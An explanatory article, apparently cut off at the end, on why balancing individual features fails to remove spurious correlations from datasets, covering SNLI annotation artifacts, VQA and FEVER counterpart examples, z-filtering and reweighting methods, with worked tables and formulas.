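# Why balancing individual features does not remove spurious correlations from datasets

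## What it means to balance a dataset

In machine learning, balancing a dataset means changing its mix of examples until simple properties of the inputs stop predicting the answers. Dataset builders do this because a model learns whatever patterns predict the answers in its training examples, including patterns that have little to do with the task. Such a pattern is usually called a spurious correlation. It links a property of the input to the answer in a way that a model should not rely on, though authors disagree about which links qualify. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) notes that related work also uses the terms shortcuts, dataset bias and simplicity bias. The strictest form of balancing requires that no property on its own carry any information about the answer.

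### Labels, features and shortcuts

A labelled dataset pairs each input with a label, the answer that people have judged correct. A classifier is a program that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. Dataset builders commonly split the data at random into a training set, which is used to adjust the classifier, and a test set, which is used to measure its accuracy on new examples. A feature is any property of an input that someone can check or compute, such as the length of a sentence, whether a text contains a certain word, or whether an image contains a certain object.

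Researchers have studied the problem most closely in natural language inference. In this task, a classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (labeled "neutral"). In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built the Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) corpus of 570,152 sentence pairs by showing photo captions to about 2,500 crowd workers. For each caption, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. In one pair, the premise describes a man inspecting a uniform, the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping", and the label is contradiction.

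Many of the contradiction sentences in SNLI describe someone sleeping. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) ranks SNLI's content words by how strongly they are associated with each label, using a statistic that also accounts for word frequency, and the top three words for contradiction are "sleeping", "nobody" and "cat". In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) explain that sleep contradicts almost any activity in a caption, a negation such as "nobody" contradicts almost anything, and cats probably come up because so many of the photos show dogs. They call such patterns annotation artifacts, meaning correlations between a feature and a label that arise from the way people wrote, selected or labelled the data.

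An artifact makes a shortcut possible, meaning a rule that predicts a dataset's labels without doing the task the dataset is meant to test. An example is "if the hypothesis contains *sleeping*, answer contradiction". This rule ignores the premise, so it gives the wrong answer when the premise describes a child dozing in a car seat.

One way to test how far such rules can go is to train a partial-input model, a classifier that receives only part of the input. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained one on SNLI's hypotheses without the premises. It reached 69.0% accuracy on the test set, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. The label is supposed to describe a relation between two sentences, so a classifier that receives only one of them should not do this well. Poliak and colleagues allow that some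 of what it learns may be real knowledge about the world, but they could trace much of it to particular words.

A classifier with access to both sentences might still ignore these clues and do the task properly. To check, Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into "Easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "Hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of the three full models they tested scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on Easy and 72.7% on Hard. The Hard score is far above guessing, so the model had learned more than shortcuts, and the Hard examples may be difficult for other reasons too. Even so, the overall score overstates how well the model did when the hypothesis alone gave no help.

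An ordinary test set cannot reveal this, because a random split gives it the same artifacts as the training set. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives the example of a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but because it had learned the positions rather than the shapes, its performance fell to the level of random guessing when position was no longer correlated with shape.

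### Balance for a single word

Single-feature balance is the condition that, among the examples with a given feature, every label is equally frequent. In symbols, for every feature x_i and every label y in the set of labels Y,

p(y | x_i) = 1/|Y|

where |Y| is the number of labels. SNLI has three, so each label should account for a third of the hypotheses that contain "sleeping", a third of those that contain "cat", and so on through the vocabulary. What counts as one feature is partly a matter of choice. Studies of text mostly take single words.

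We can check the condition for one word by dividing the number of times it occurs with a label by the number of times it occurs at all: p(y | w) = count(w, y) / count(w). In the part of SNLI that Poliak and colleagues tabulated, "sleeping" occurs 108 times, 95 of them (88%) with contradiction. They report only the total and the contradiction share, so this table's split of the other 13 into 6 and 7 is illustrative.

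| Hypotheses with "sleeping" | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Total | Share with contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 6 | 7 | 95 | 108 | 0.88 |
| After deleting every contradiction | 6 | 7 | 0 | 13 | 0.00 |
| Balanced by removing examples | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 0.33 |
| Balanced by adding examples | 95 | 95 | 95 | 285 | 0.33 |

In the data as collected, the rule "*sleeping* means contradiction" is right 88% of the time. In either balanced version it is right a third of the time, no better than guessing at random among three labels. Deleting every contradiction that contains "sleeping" does not balance the data, as the second row shows, because the word then perfectly predicts that the label is not contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues made this point about the word "no", and suggested that dataset builders might do better to balance artifacts across labels than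 to try to eliminate them.

The two balanced rows also differ a good deal in cost. Removal throws away 90 of the 108 examples, while addition requires somebody to write 177 new ones. For "nobody" there may be no choice: all 52 occurrences in the same tabulation go with contradiction, so there is nothing to match them against, and balancing by removal would take the word out of the data entirely. (In a larger sample of SNLI, Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, found "Nobody" 592 times, 93% of them with contradiction. The exceptions exist, but they are few.)

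Every SNLI worker had to write one hypothesis per label, and the validated examples divide almost evenly among the three labels. A dataset can therefore be balanced in the everyday sense, with as many contradictions as entailments, even though individual words in it are heavily skewed toward particular labels.

Balancing only the few most informative words would not be enough either. "Sleeping" occurs 1,747 times in Proebsting and Poliak's sample of roughly 134,000 pairs, so it can affect little more than 1% of them. When they trained a simple word-counting classifier on only the ten most informative words in the hypotheses, it barely beat the most-common-label baseline on SNLI, whereas the same kind of classifier with the whole vocabulary reached 64%. The signal in SNLI is spread thinly over many words, which is why the condition covers every feature rather than a list of words known to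 be predictive.

Proebsting and Poliak mainly studied data written by language models, a newer method. They gave SNLI's original crowd worker instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. The words that gave away the label were stronger clues than in the human-written original. Ten words were now enough for more than 60% accuracy, and a fine-tuned neural classifier that received only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96%, against 72% on the original. In GPT-4's sentences, "swimming" and "pool" were signs of contradiction, in addition to "sleeping". These were unfiltered outputs from 2023 models, and a careful dataset builder would screen them, but using language models to write the sentences did not by itself remove the artifacts.

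### Two reasons to balance

People balance datasets with two different aims, which the literature often conflates. Balancing a test set is meant to make scores more informative, since a high score is better evidence that the classifier does the task if the known shortcuts no longer work. Balancing a training set is meant to produce a better classifier, on the theory that a model that can't rely on the shortcut will have to learn something else.

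An early experiment on visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about an image, shows the two effects separately. The language of the original dataset, VQA, had such strong regularities that answering "yes" to every question beginning with "Do you see a" scored 87%, without using the image or the rest of the question. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) balanced the answers to each question, because they saw that evening out the answers over the whole dataset would not help: the opening words of a question would still predict its answer. For each question and image, workers looked for a similar image to which the same question had a different answer. The team then trained and tested models on the old and new data in several combinations. The accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

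| Model | Original training, original test | Original training, balanced test | Balanced training of similar size, balanced test | Full balanced training, balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only, no image | 48.2 | 41.4 | 41.5 | 43.0 |
| d-LSTM | 54.4 | 47.6 | 49.2 | 51.6 |
| HieCoAtt | 57.1 | 50.3 | 51.9 | 54.6 |
| MCB | 60.4 | 54.2 | 56.1 | 59.1 |

The first two columns of figures use the same training data but different tests. Every model loses six to seven points from the first column to the second, and the three models with access to the image lose about as much as the one without it. This is roughly what one would expect if part of the original scores had come from the wording of the questions.

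The next step shows the effect of balanced training, because the test set stays fixed and the amount of training data is about the same. The three image models gain only 1.6 to 1.9 points, and the question-only model gains almost nothing. Training on the full balanced set, which is about twice as large, adds another two to three points for the image models, more than balancing did. The same workers' procedure also produced the test set, so these gains don't show how well the models would do on images and questions from elsewhere.

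The balance was also incomplete, since workers could find no suitable second image for 22% of the questions. The question-only model still scored well above the 24% that comes from always answering "yes". *Yin and Yang* (2015), an earlier and smaller study of yes/no questions, found the same two effects. A model without the image dropped from 79% to 66% when the test was balanced, and models with the image did better on the balanced test after balanced training.

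These systems are a decade old, but the distinction is still useful. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) separate "training failures", where biased training data keep a model from generalizing, from "evaluation failures", where the test set itself contains artifacts that a model can exploit (*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*). Their examples of evaluation failures come from recent tests of models that take both images and text. One part of CV-Bench asks which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 questions that mention one.

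The two kinds of failure can also make each other worse. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 questions made from the same templates as VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about video. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points when they withheld it. Anyone who saw only the first number would conclude that the model had become much better at spatial reasoning.

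Balancing a test set is useful if the shortcuts its builders know about no longer improve a model's score, even if other shortcuts remain. For a training set, removing the known shortcuts is not enough, because a model that can't use one shortcut may learn another. Whether it learns the task instead depends on what else in the data still predicts the label.

### What is in dispute

We therefore need to ask what a model can still learn once every feature is balanced, and what balancing is then good for. Geirhos and colleagues' stars and moons already suggest that a model can still learn something besides the task. If each shape appears equally often in its two corners, then "top" goes with stars and moons equally often, and so does "right". Vertical and horizontal position are each balanced, but the corner still determines the shape.

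*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) proposes single-feature balance as a general standard. It argues that in language understanding no single feature should carry information about the label, and that researchers need data that meets this standard "both to evaluate systems and (presumably) to train them". The main challenge comes from *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022). It argues that balancing single words leaves combinations of words to exploit, that balancing all the combinations as well would leave nothing to learn, and that some of the correlations are knowledge a model ought to have.

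## Why single-feature correlations appear in collected data

People who write examples for a dataset have habits that tie particular words to particular labels. Bowman and colleagues gave every SNLI worker the same worked example. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions listed "There are animals outdoors" as a true sentence, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as one that might be true, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a false one. Gururangan and colleagues found that "animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most typical of entailment in the finished corpus, and that purpose clauses, such as "to catch a stick", were typical of neutral sentences. They think the example probably primed the workers.

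Other habits save workers effort. They probably negated captions because this is a quick way to contradict them, as *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) suggests. For example, "A boy in a large pool" becomes "Nobody is in a pool". Deleting words from the caption is an easy way to write a true sentence. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, against 0.2% of the others. Entailed hypotheses also tend to be short, and about half of all hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral, so sentence length alone is a clue to the label.

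### A model of biased writing

Gardner and colleagues describe the effect of such habits with a simple model. It has two labels, 0 and 1, and leaves out correlations that would arise even if the writers were unbiased. Before any bias enters, single-feature balance holds, so half of the examples with feature i have label 1. A writer draws an example at random from this balanced source. If it has feature i and label 0, the writer discards it with probability r and draws again. The writer keeps all examples that are not discarded.

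Suppose the feature is the word "amazing" in a film review, label 1 means a positive review, and r is 0.1. Of 200 draws that contain "amazing", 100 are positive and 100 are negative. The writer keeps all the positive ones and, on average, 90 of the negative ones. The share of positive reviews among the kept reviews with "amazing" is then 100/190, or 0.526, instead of 0.5.

For the general case, let f be the share of examples with the feature in the balanced source. On each draw, the probability of getting an example with the feature and label 1 is f/2. The probability of getting one with the feature and label 0 is also f/2, and the writer discards a fraction r of these. The writer therefore keeps a draw with probability 1 − fr/2, and dividing by this number gives the probabilities in the finished dataset:

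p(y=1, x_i=1) = (f/2) / (1 − fr/2) = f / (2 − fr)

p(x_i=1) = (f/2 + f(1−r)/2) / (1 − fr/2) = f(2 − r) / (2 − fr)

Dividing the first line by the second gives the label rate among examples with the feature:

p(y=1 | x_i=1) = 1 / (2 − r)

The rate is 0.5 when r is 0 and rises to 1 as r approaches 1. Because f cancels out, a given rejection probability skews rare and common words equally.

Gardner and colleagues offer the model as a first approximation to the outcome of many kinds of bias, and it is easy to analyse. They do not claim that anybody writes by drawing and discarding examples. A worker asked for a false sentence may simply think of "sleeping".

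In a real dataset, the observed rate also varies by chance. If n examples contain the feature, each has label 1 with probability 1/(2−r) and label 0 with probability (1−r)/(2−r). The variance of the observed rate is the product of these two probabilities divided by n:

variance = (1 − r) / ((2 − r)² n)

Gardner and colleagues print this variance with an extra square over the whole fraction (1−r)/(2−r)². That must be a slip, because at r = 0 it would give 1/(16n), whereas their statistical test uses the correct value of 1/(4n). The slip does not affect their argument, because in either version the variance shrinks as n grows while the expected rate stays at 1/(2−r). Collecting more examples in the same way therefore gives a more precise estimate of the biased rate but does not bring the rate closer to 0.5.

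### How much data it takes to detect a bias

To decide whether an observed rate p̂ is too far from balance to be a matter of chance, Gardner and colleagues compute a z-statistic, which expresses the distance in standard errors:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here p₀ is the balanced rate, 1/2 for two labels. The test flags a word if z exceeds a critical value z*. For two labels, this is the same as saying that the observed rate exceeds

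1/2 + z* / (2√n)

The choice of z* has to account for the number of words tested. At a significance level of 0.01 per word, a test of 28,000 words would flag about 280 of them even in perfectly balanced data. Gardner and colleagues therefore apply the Bonferroni correction, dividing 0.01 by 28,000, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm to about 1% and puts z* at about 4.96.

The correction makes false positives rare but weak biases hard to detect. The expected rate under the rejection model meets the threshold when n = (z*(2 − r)/r)².

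| Rejection probability r | Expected label rate | Occurrences at which the expected rate meets the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.503 | about 970,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.526 | about 8,900 |
| 0.25 | 0.571 | about 1,200 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | about 220 |

Even at these counts, the test would miss the bias about half the time, since the observed rate is as likely to fall below its expected value as above it. For r = 0.1, a 95% chance of detection requires nearly 16,000 occurrences. With 1,000 occurrences, the threshold is 0.578, and the test would detect the bias in only about one in 2,000 datasets. The test can't flag a word that occurs fewer than 25 times, because the threshold is then above 1.

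A small dataset can pass the significance test and still be biased. In Gardner and colleagues' model, the expected deviation from the competency standard is the same at every dataset size, but as the dataset grows, more words have a statistically significant deviation and are flagged. Their statement that realistic datasets will "increasingly deviate" from the standard as they grow therefore fits the number of flagged words, not the expected deviation. They saw this increase in SNLI, where a random 24% sample of the training data had many fewer flagged words than the full set, although the same workers had written both under the same instructions.

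*CKBP v2* (2023), which presents a benchmark of commonsense knowledge, applied the test to a vocabulary of 3,852 words, set aside words that occurred fewer than 20 times, and flagged 83. It concluded that the benchmark contains relatively few artifacts and that the flagged words are too infrequent to do much harm. That may be right, but the test could also have flagged few words because most occurred too seldom for it to detect a moderate bias.

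The label rate measures the size of a bias, while the z-statistic measures the evidence that one exists, so it is a mistake to read a high z-statistic as a strong bias. In the SNLI sample used in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024), "Nobody" appears with contradiction 93% of the time and "sleeping" 84% of the time. With p₀ = 1/3 for three labels, "sleeping" still has the higher z-statistic, about 45 compared with about 31, because it occurs three times as often. The formula also assumes that occurrences are independent, which isn't quite true if one worker uses the same phrase repeatedly.

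### Weak biases in SNLI, and in models trained on it

When Gardner and colleagues ran the test on all of SNLI, they found many more skewed words than earlier work had suggested. Gururangan and colleagues had ranked words by pointwise mutual information, log(p(y|x_i)/p(y)), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would by chance. When the labels are balanced, this is the same as ranking words by the share of their examples that have the label, although Gururangan and colleagues smoothed the counts to keep rare words from dominating. This ranking favors strongly skewed words like "nobody" over common words with a slight skew. When words are ranked by z-statistic instead, the top two for neutral are "for" and "to", and the top word for entailment is "there". The example sentences shown to SNLI workers also included "to" under neutral and "there" under entailment.

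A slight skew in a common word would matter little if models ignored it, so Gardner and colleagues tested how two language models respond to single words. They used ALBERT-base fine-tuned on SNLI and RoBERTa-base fine-tuned on RTE, a much smaller inference dataset. They assigned each word that occurred at least 20 times to the label for which its z-statistic was highest, then took the 50 words with the highest and the 50 with the lowest z-statistics for each label. They gave the model each word twice, once as the whole premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the whole hypothesis with an empty premise. They then averaged the probability that the model gave to the label and compared the two groups.

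| Training data | Label | Difference between high-z and low-z words (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Entailment | 14.7 |
| SNLI | Neutral | 7.9 |
| SNLI | Contradiction | 12.5 |
| RTE | Entailment | 2.2 |

The models had thus learned to associate the high-z words with their labels, much more strongly on SNLI than on RTE. Gardner and colleagues attribute the difference to dataset size, since RTE has about a hundredth as much data. That is plausible, but the two models also differ. They also warn that one-word inputs are very unnatural and may not show how a model treats the same words in a full sentence. They used one-word inputs because replacing words in real sentences would mostly have produced nonsense. Each figure is also an average over 50 words, so it does not separate the effect of slightly skewed words like "to" from that of extreme ones.

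These models were small by today's standards and had been trained on the data that contained the artifacts. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight recent large language models without such training. They worked mainly with MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with texts from more genres. To make sure the models had not already seen the test items, they built 316 new ones in two styles. In one style, the hypotheses followed MultiNLI's instructions and examples. In the other, the language models writing the hypotheses were told to avoid the best-known clues, such as negation in contradictions.

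Talman and Chatzikyriakidis then deleted all the nouns, which makes many items hard or impossible for a person to judge but leaves words like "not" in place. The models kept 50–75% of their above-chance accuracy on the MultiNLI-style items and 37–57% on the others, and all eight did better on the MultiNLI style. When only nouns and verbs remained, so that "not" and "never" were gone, all seven models tested did better on the other items, keeping 62–74% against 42–59% on the MultiNLI style. This is what one would expect if the models use function words when they have little other information. It doesn't show that they depend on these words, since all eight scored between 93% and 98% on the items written without the clues when the sentences were complete. The two sets of hypotheses also differed in length, and most items had only one human annotator.

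### When more annotators help

If these correlations come from writers' habits, hiring more writers might weaken them. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, found strong effects of individual writers in two of the three datasets they studied. One was OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions written by 84 people, one of whom wrote 24% of the examples. For each of five groups of five writers, they trained a model without the group's questions and then tested it on them. Accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size.

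To check whether those writers had simply written harder questions, Geva and colleagues held out the most productive writers one at a time, then moved 10–30% of each writer's questions into the training data. Accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points in both OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the model had lacked information about how these people wrote. The same step made almost no difference in MultiNLI, which has 380 writers and about 400,000 examples. Geva and colleagues suggest that this may be because MultiNLI is larger and the work was spread more evenly among its writers.

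Gardner and colleagues use the rejection model to explain when adding writers reduces these correlations. They give each writer separate rejection probabilities and allow writers to discard examples with either label. Suppose one writer discards 10% of the negative reviews with "amazing", and another discards 10% of the positive ones. The share of their remaining "amazing" reviews that are positive is 0.526 for the first writer and 0.474 for the second, and the pooled rate is exactly 0.5. If only one writer in ten has the first writer's bias, the rest have none, and all ten use the word equally often, the pooled rate is about 0.503. Adding more writers brings the rate closer to 0.5 as long as their biases are unrelated and no small group writes most of the data.

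But if all the writers lean the same way, the pooled rate stays at 0.526 no matter how many writers there are. SNLI had about 2,500 writers and MultiNLI had 380. Gururangan and colleagues tested a simple classifier that received only the hypothesis, and it scored 67% on SNLI and 54% on MultiNLI, where guessing the most common label would give about 35%. Neither number of writers was enough to remove the artifacts, but this does not show that extra writers made things worse, because the two corpora differ in other ways too.

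Writers develop similar habits partly because they are given the same instructions. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined the example questions that 14 benchmarks had shown to their workers. On average, 73% of a benchmark's examples followed a single pattern, such as "How long…", and so did about 60% of the questions that workers wrote. In two of the benchmarks, the pattern was much less common in questions collected without examples in the instructions. They measured how often a pattern occurred but not whether it predicted the answer, so their result shows how workers come to share a habit, but not how that habit becomes correlated with the answer.

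Proebsting and Poliak gave language models SNLI's original instructions, and the models' hypotheses contained some of the same clues to the label as the human-written ones. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on human-written hypotheses scored 72% on other human-written hypotheses and 88% on GPT-4's. Several of the words that indicated the label in the models' hypotheses came from the prompt, including "There" for entailment in GPT-4's and "couch" for contradiction in Mistral's. SNLI may also have been in GPT-4's training data, although GPT-4's hypotheses shared few words with the originals. In either case, adding GPT-4 to the pool of writers would have reinforced the existing bias.

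To make writers' biases less alike, Parmar and colleagues recommend giving each writer a different random sample of examples from a growing pool. Gardner and colleagues suggest prompting writers with images instead of text, or asking them to include randomly chosen words.

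## How datasets are balanced

Once a dataset exists, it is too late to give better instructions, but its builders can still add, discard, reweight, or edit examples.

### Adding counterparts

Goyal and colleagues built VQA 2.0, the balanced version of VQA, by looking for a second image for each question. They ran every image through an image recognition network and compared the activations of one of its last layers to find similar images. A worker then saw the question, its original answer and the 24 images most similar to the original image, and chose one for which the question made sense but had a different answer. ("What is the woman doing?" makes sense only if the image shows a woman.) Ten other workers answered the question for the new image, and their most common answer became its label.

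For a yes/no question, a successful pair has one "yes" and one "no", so every word in the question occurs equally often with both answers. Other questions have many possible answers, and a pair covers only two of them. In the original data, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is". After balancing, "tennis" and "baseball" were less dominant, but the answers were still far from equally frequent. The entropy of the answers, a measure of how evenly they are spread, rose by 56% on average across question types.

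Workers found no counterpart for 22% of the questions. Sometimes the object the question asked about was so small that the similar images did not contain it, and a longer list of candidates might have helped. In other cases, suitable images are hard to find, such as photos of a banana that isn't yellow or of a woman flying.

Although Schwartz and Stanovsky describe the second image as "guaranteed to lead to a different answer", the new answer was the same as the old one for about 9% of the questions, because people disagreed or the first worker had made a mistake. These gaps raise the score a model can get without the images. If the 9% refers to the questions that received a second image, a model that had memorised one correct answer to every question could score about 60%, compared with 50% if the pairs were perfect, ignoring the partial credit in VQA's scoring.

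In text datasets, people can write the counterpart. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, did this for FEVER, a dataset in which a model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or gives too little information. They took a claim and its evidence, then wrote a second claim and second piece of evidence that stated a contrary fact. Pairing each claim with each piece of evidence gives four examples.

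| | Evidence: Tim Roth is English | Evidence: Tim Roth is American |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: Tim Roth is an English actor | Supports | Refutes |
| Claim: Tim Roth is an American actor | Refutes | Supports |

Each claim and each piece of evidence appears once with each label, so every word and phrase in them has a label rate of exactly 0.5. Schuster and colleagues made 956 examples from 239 original pairs, leaving out the "too little information" label. Two people relabelled 285 of these and agreed with the intended label 94% of the time. The team considered the procedure too expensive for a training set and used the examples only as a test set.

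Language models have since made it cheaper. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* first ranks pairs of adjacent words in SNLI's hypotheses by

log(count(w, y)) × log(p(y|w)/p(y))

where w is the word pair and y the label. The first factor favours frequent word pairs and the second favours skewed ones. For contradiction, "nobody is" comes first, with 1,784 occurrences, all of them contradictions. If the first factor is the plain frequency rather than its logarithm, "in the" comes first, although only 42% of its examples are contradictions.

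GPT-5 mini then edited the premises of examples containing the top-ranked word pairs so that the label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", it changed the premise to put two boys on a trampoline inside, which turned an entailment into a contradiction. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the edits, and only examples that both models approved were kept. This produced 14,631 new training examples to go with the same number of originals. Because GPT-5 mini judged its own edits, it may have missed some of its mistakes.

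In the paired examples used for evaluation, the label rates of the top word pairs fell from nearly 1 to 0.5. A balanced rate would be one third, because SNLI has three labels. The procedure turns contradictions into entailments, so "nobody is" now occurs half the time with each of these labels and never with neutral. A classifier can still use the phrase to rule out neutral. The training data are less balanced than the pairs, because half of the examples in each pass through the data are a fresh random sample of ordinary SNLI. This sampling keeps the model from getting worse at the original data but brings back some of the skew.

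### Filtering

Filtering requires no new writing, but it does require a lot of data to throw away. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, developed an algorithm called z-filtering, which uses the z-statistic to decide which examples to keep. It covers the following features:

- single words and pairs of adjacent words, counted separately for the premise and the hypothesis
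- the length of the hypothesis, and its length relative to the premise
- the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise
- the label predicted by a hypothesis-only model
- a "null feature" that every example has

The hypothesis-only model's prediction combines clues spread over many words. In SNLI, its z-statistics are above 420 for all three labels, while the highest for any single word is about 102.

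The algorithm builds up a set of accepted examples in batches:

1. Start with an empty set, or with an existing dataset as a seed.
2. Compute the z-statistic of every feature for every label in the accepted set.
3. For each label, list the 20 features with the highest z-statistics.
4. Go through the next batch of candidates. Reject a candidate if it has any feature on the list for its own label, and accept it otherwise.
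5. Repeat from step 2 until no candidates are left.

Suppose "sleeping" is on the list for contradiction. The filter then rejects every contradiction containing "sleeping", but it still accepts entailment and neutral examples with the word unless they contain a feature listed for their own label. The share of contradictions among the accepted examples with "sleeping" falls until the word drops off the list. The null feature balances the labels overall in the same way. If neutral examples become too common, the null feature enters the neutral list, and the filter rejects all neutral candidates until it drops off again.

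The list always contains 20 features, however small their skew, so the filter reduces the skew of the most skewed features to a common level rather than to zero. In one filtered version of SNLI, which also includes generated examples, the top five features for entailment all have z-statistics of 17.4 or 17.5, compared with 90 to 422 for the top five in the original. These values are still far above Gardner and colleagues' threshold of about 5. For a word that occurs 100,000 times, a z-statistic of 17 means that about 36% of its occurrences have the label, which is close to the balanced 33%, but for a word that occurs 1,000 times, it means that about 59% do.

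Even this partial balance requires discarding much of the data. When applied to SNLI itself, z-filtering kept only 127,000 of 549,000 examples. To replace the lost examples, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 large, an early language model, to write new ones in the style of SNLI. The model had also learned the artifacts, and z-filtering removed about 85% of what it wrote.

They therefore trained the generator further, making the accepted examples more likely and the words that had led to rejections less likely. They sampled five million examples from the new generator and discarded those whose stated label had a probability below 95% according to a classifier trained on SNLI. After z-filtering, they had about 928,000 examples, including the accepted part of SNLI.

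The probability check removed mostly ungrammatical or wrongly labelled text, but it may also have worked against the balancing. A classifier trained on SNLI has probably learned some of that dataset's artifacts, so it could give the highest probabilities to examples that follow them. Some odd examples also got through, such as a premise about a hair stylist with the hypothesis "A hailer is performing surgery".

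Filtering, like any method that balances data by removing examples, can remove almost every instance of a word such as "nobody". Gardner and colleagues also find it unsatisfying to discard a whole example because of one word in it.

Some filters use a model instead of word counts. AFLite, for example, filters examples using a pretrained model. Dataset Cartography, developed by Swayamdipta and colleagues, sorts examples by how a model's predictions change during training and labels an example "ambiguous" if the probability the model gives the correct label varies a lot. To test whether selecting ambiguous examples also reduces word-level skew, Gardner and colleagues took the ambiguous examples in SNLI, removed some to make the labels equally frequent, and compared the rest with a random sample of the same size.

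Far fewer words deviated significantly from balance in the ambiguous examples, and the difference was not limited to extreme words like "nobody". The two samples were the same size, so dataset size cannot explain the difference, but a word may still occur less often in one sample than in the other, which could explain part of it. The result suggests that the examples whose labels a model is uncertain about are often those in which individual words are weak evidence for the label.

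Brown and colleagues recommend a similar check for test sets before release. They split a benchmark into several parts, train a model on the questions and answers, without the images or video, from all but one part, and test it on the remaining part. They repeat this for each part so that every question gets a bias score. The benchmark's designer then decides what to do with the questions that score high.

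This check finds patterns within the benchmark and is less suited to detecting questions that a model can answer from its earlier training. It found little on MMMU, a benchmark of questions that draw on specialist knowledge, although GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image. A designer who filtered by the bias score would therefore keep many of these questions.

### Subsampling and reweighting

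Suppose "amazing" occurs in 300 positive and 100 negative film reviews. Subsampling keeps all 100 negative reviews and a random 100 of the positive ones. Reweighting keeps all 400 but changes how much each one counts in the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. Each positive review gets a weight of 400/(2 × 300) = 2/3, and each negative one a weight of 400/(2 × 100) = 2, so each label has a total weight of 200 and the overall total stays at 400.

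| | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Total weight, positive | Total weight, negative | Positive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 300 | 100 | 300 | 100 | 0.75 |
| Subsampled | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Reweighted | 300 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 0.50 |

Reweighting wastes less data than subsampling. The effective sample size, a standard measure of how much information a weighted sample contains, is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 400² / (300 × (2/3)² + 100 × 2²) = 300, compared with 200 after subsampling. However, the model still has only 100 different negative reviews with "amazing" to learn from, and if one of them has the wrong label, the mistake counts double.

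Balancing one word can unbalance another. Suppose "plot" occurs in 50 positive and 50 negative reviews, and 30 of the positive ones and 10 of the negative ones also contain "amazing". If balancing "amazing" gives the positive reviews that contain it a weight of 2/3 and the negative ones a weight of 2, the positive reviews with "plot" add up to 20 + 30 × 2/3 = 40, and the negative ones to 40 + 10 × 2 = 60. "Plot" is now skewed toward negative reviews. Subsampling would have a similar effect, because the positive reviews it removes also contain other words.

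The weights therefore have to take all the words into account at once. Schuster and colleagues did this for FEVER by giving each example i a weight of 1 + α_i, where α_i is positive, and choosing the values that minimise

Σ_j max_c b_j^c + λ‖α‖

Here b_j^c is the weighted share of the examples with phrase j that have label c. The first term is small when no label dominates for any phrase, and the second keeps the weights from becoming too large. In the original training data, 83% of claims with "did not" had the label "refutes". After reweighting, the share was 35%, close to the balanced 33%.

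*Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* used a related method on four datasets, covering every word that occurred at least 100 times. Each example gets a share q_i of the total weight, and for every word j and label y the weights should satisfy

Σ q_i (over examples with word j and label y) / Σ q_i (over examples with word j) = 1/|Y|

The method sets q_i = exp(u_i) / Σ_k exp(u_k), which keeps the shares positive and makes them add up to 1. It adjusts the u_i to minimise the squared differences between the two sides. Training then multiplies each example's loss by q_i times the number of examples. The table gives the average absolute imbalance, where 0 is perfect balance. The QNLI task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and the QQP task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates.

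| Dataset | Words covered | Imbalance before | Imbalance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3,866 | 0.057 | 0.040 |
| MultiNLI | 6,854 | 0.022 | 0.084 |
| QNLI | 3,770 | 0.042 | 0.012 |
| QQP | 4,386 | 0.154 | 0.047 |

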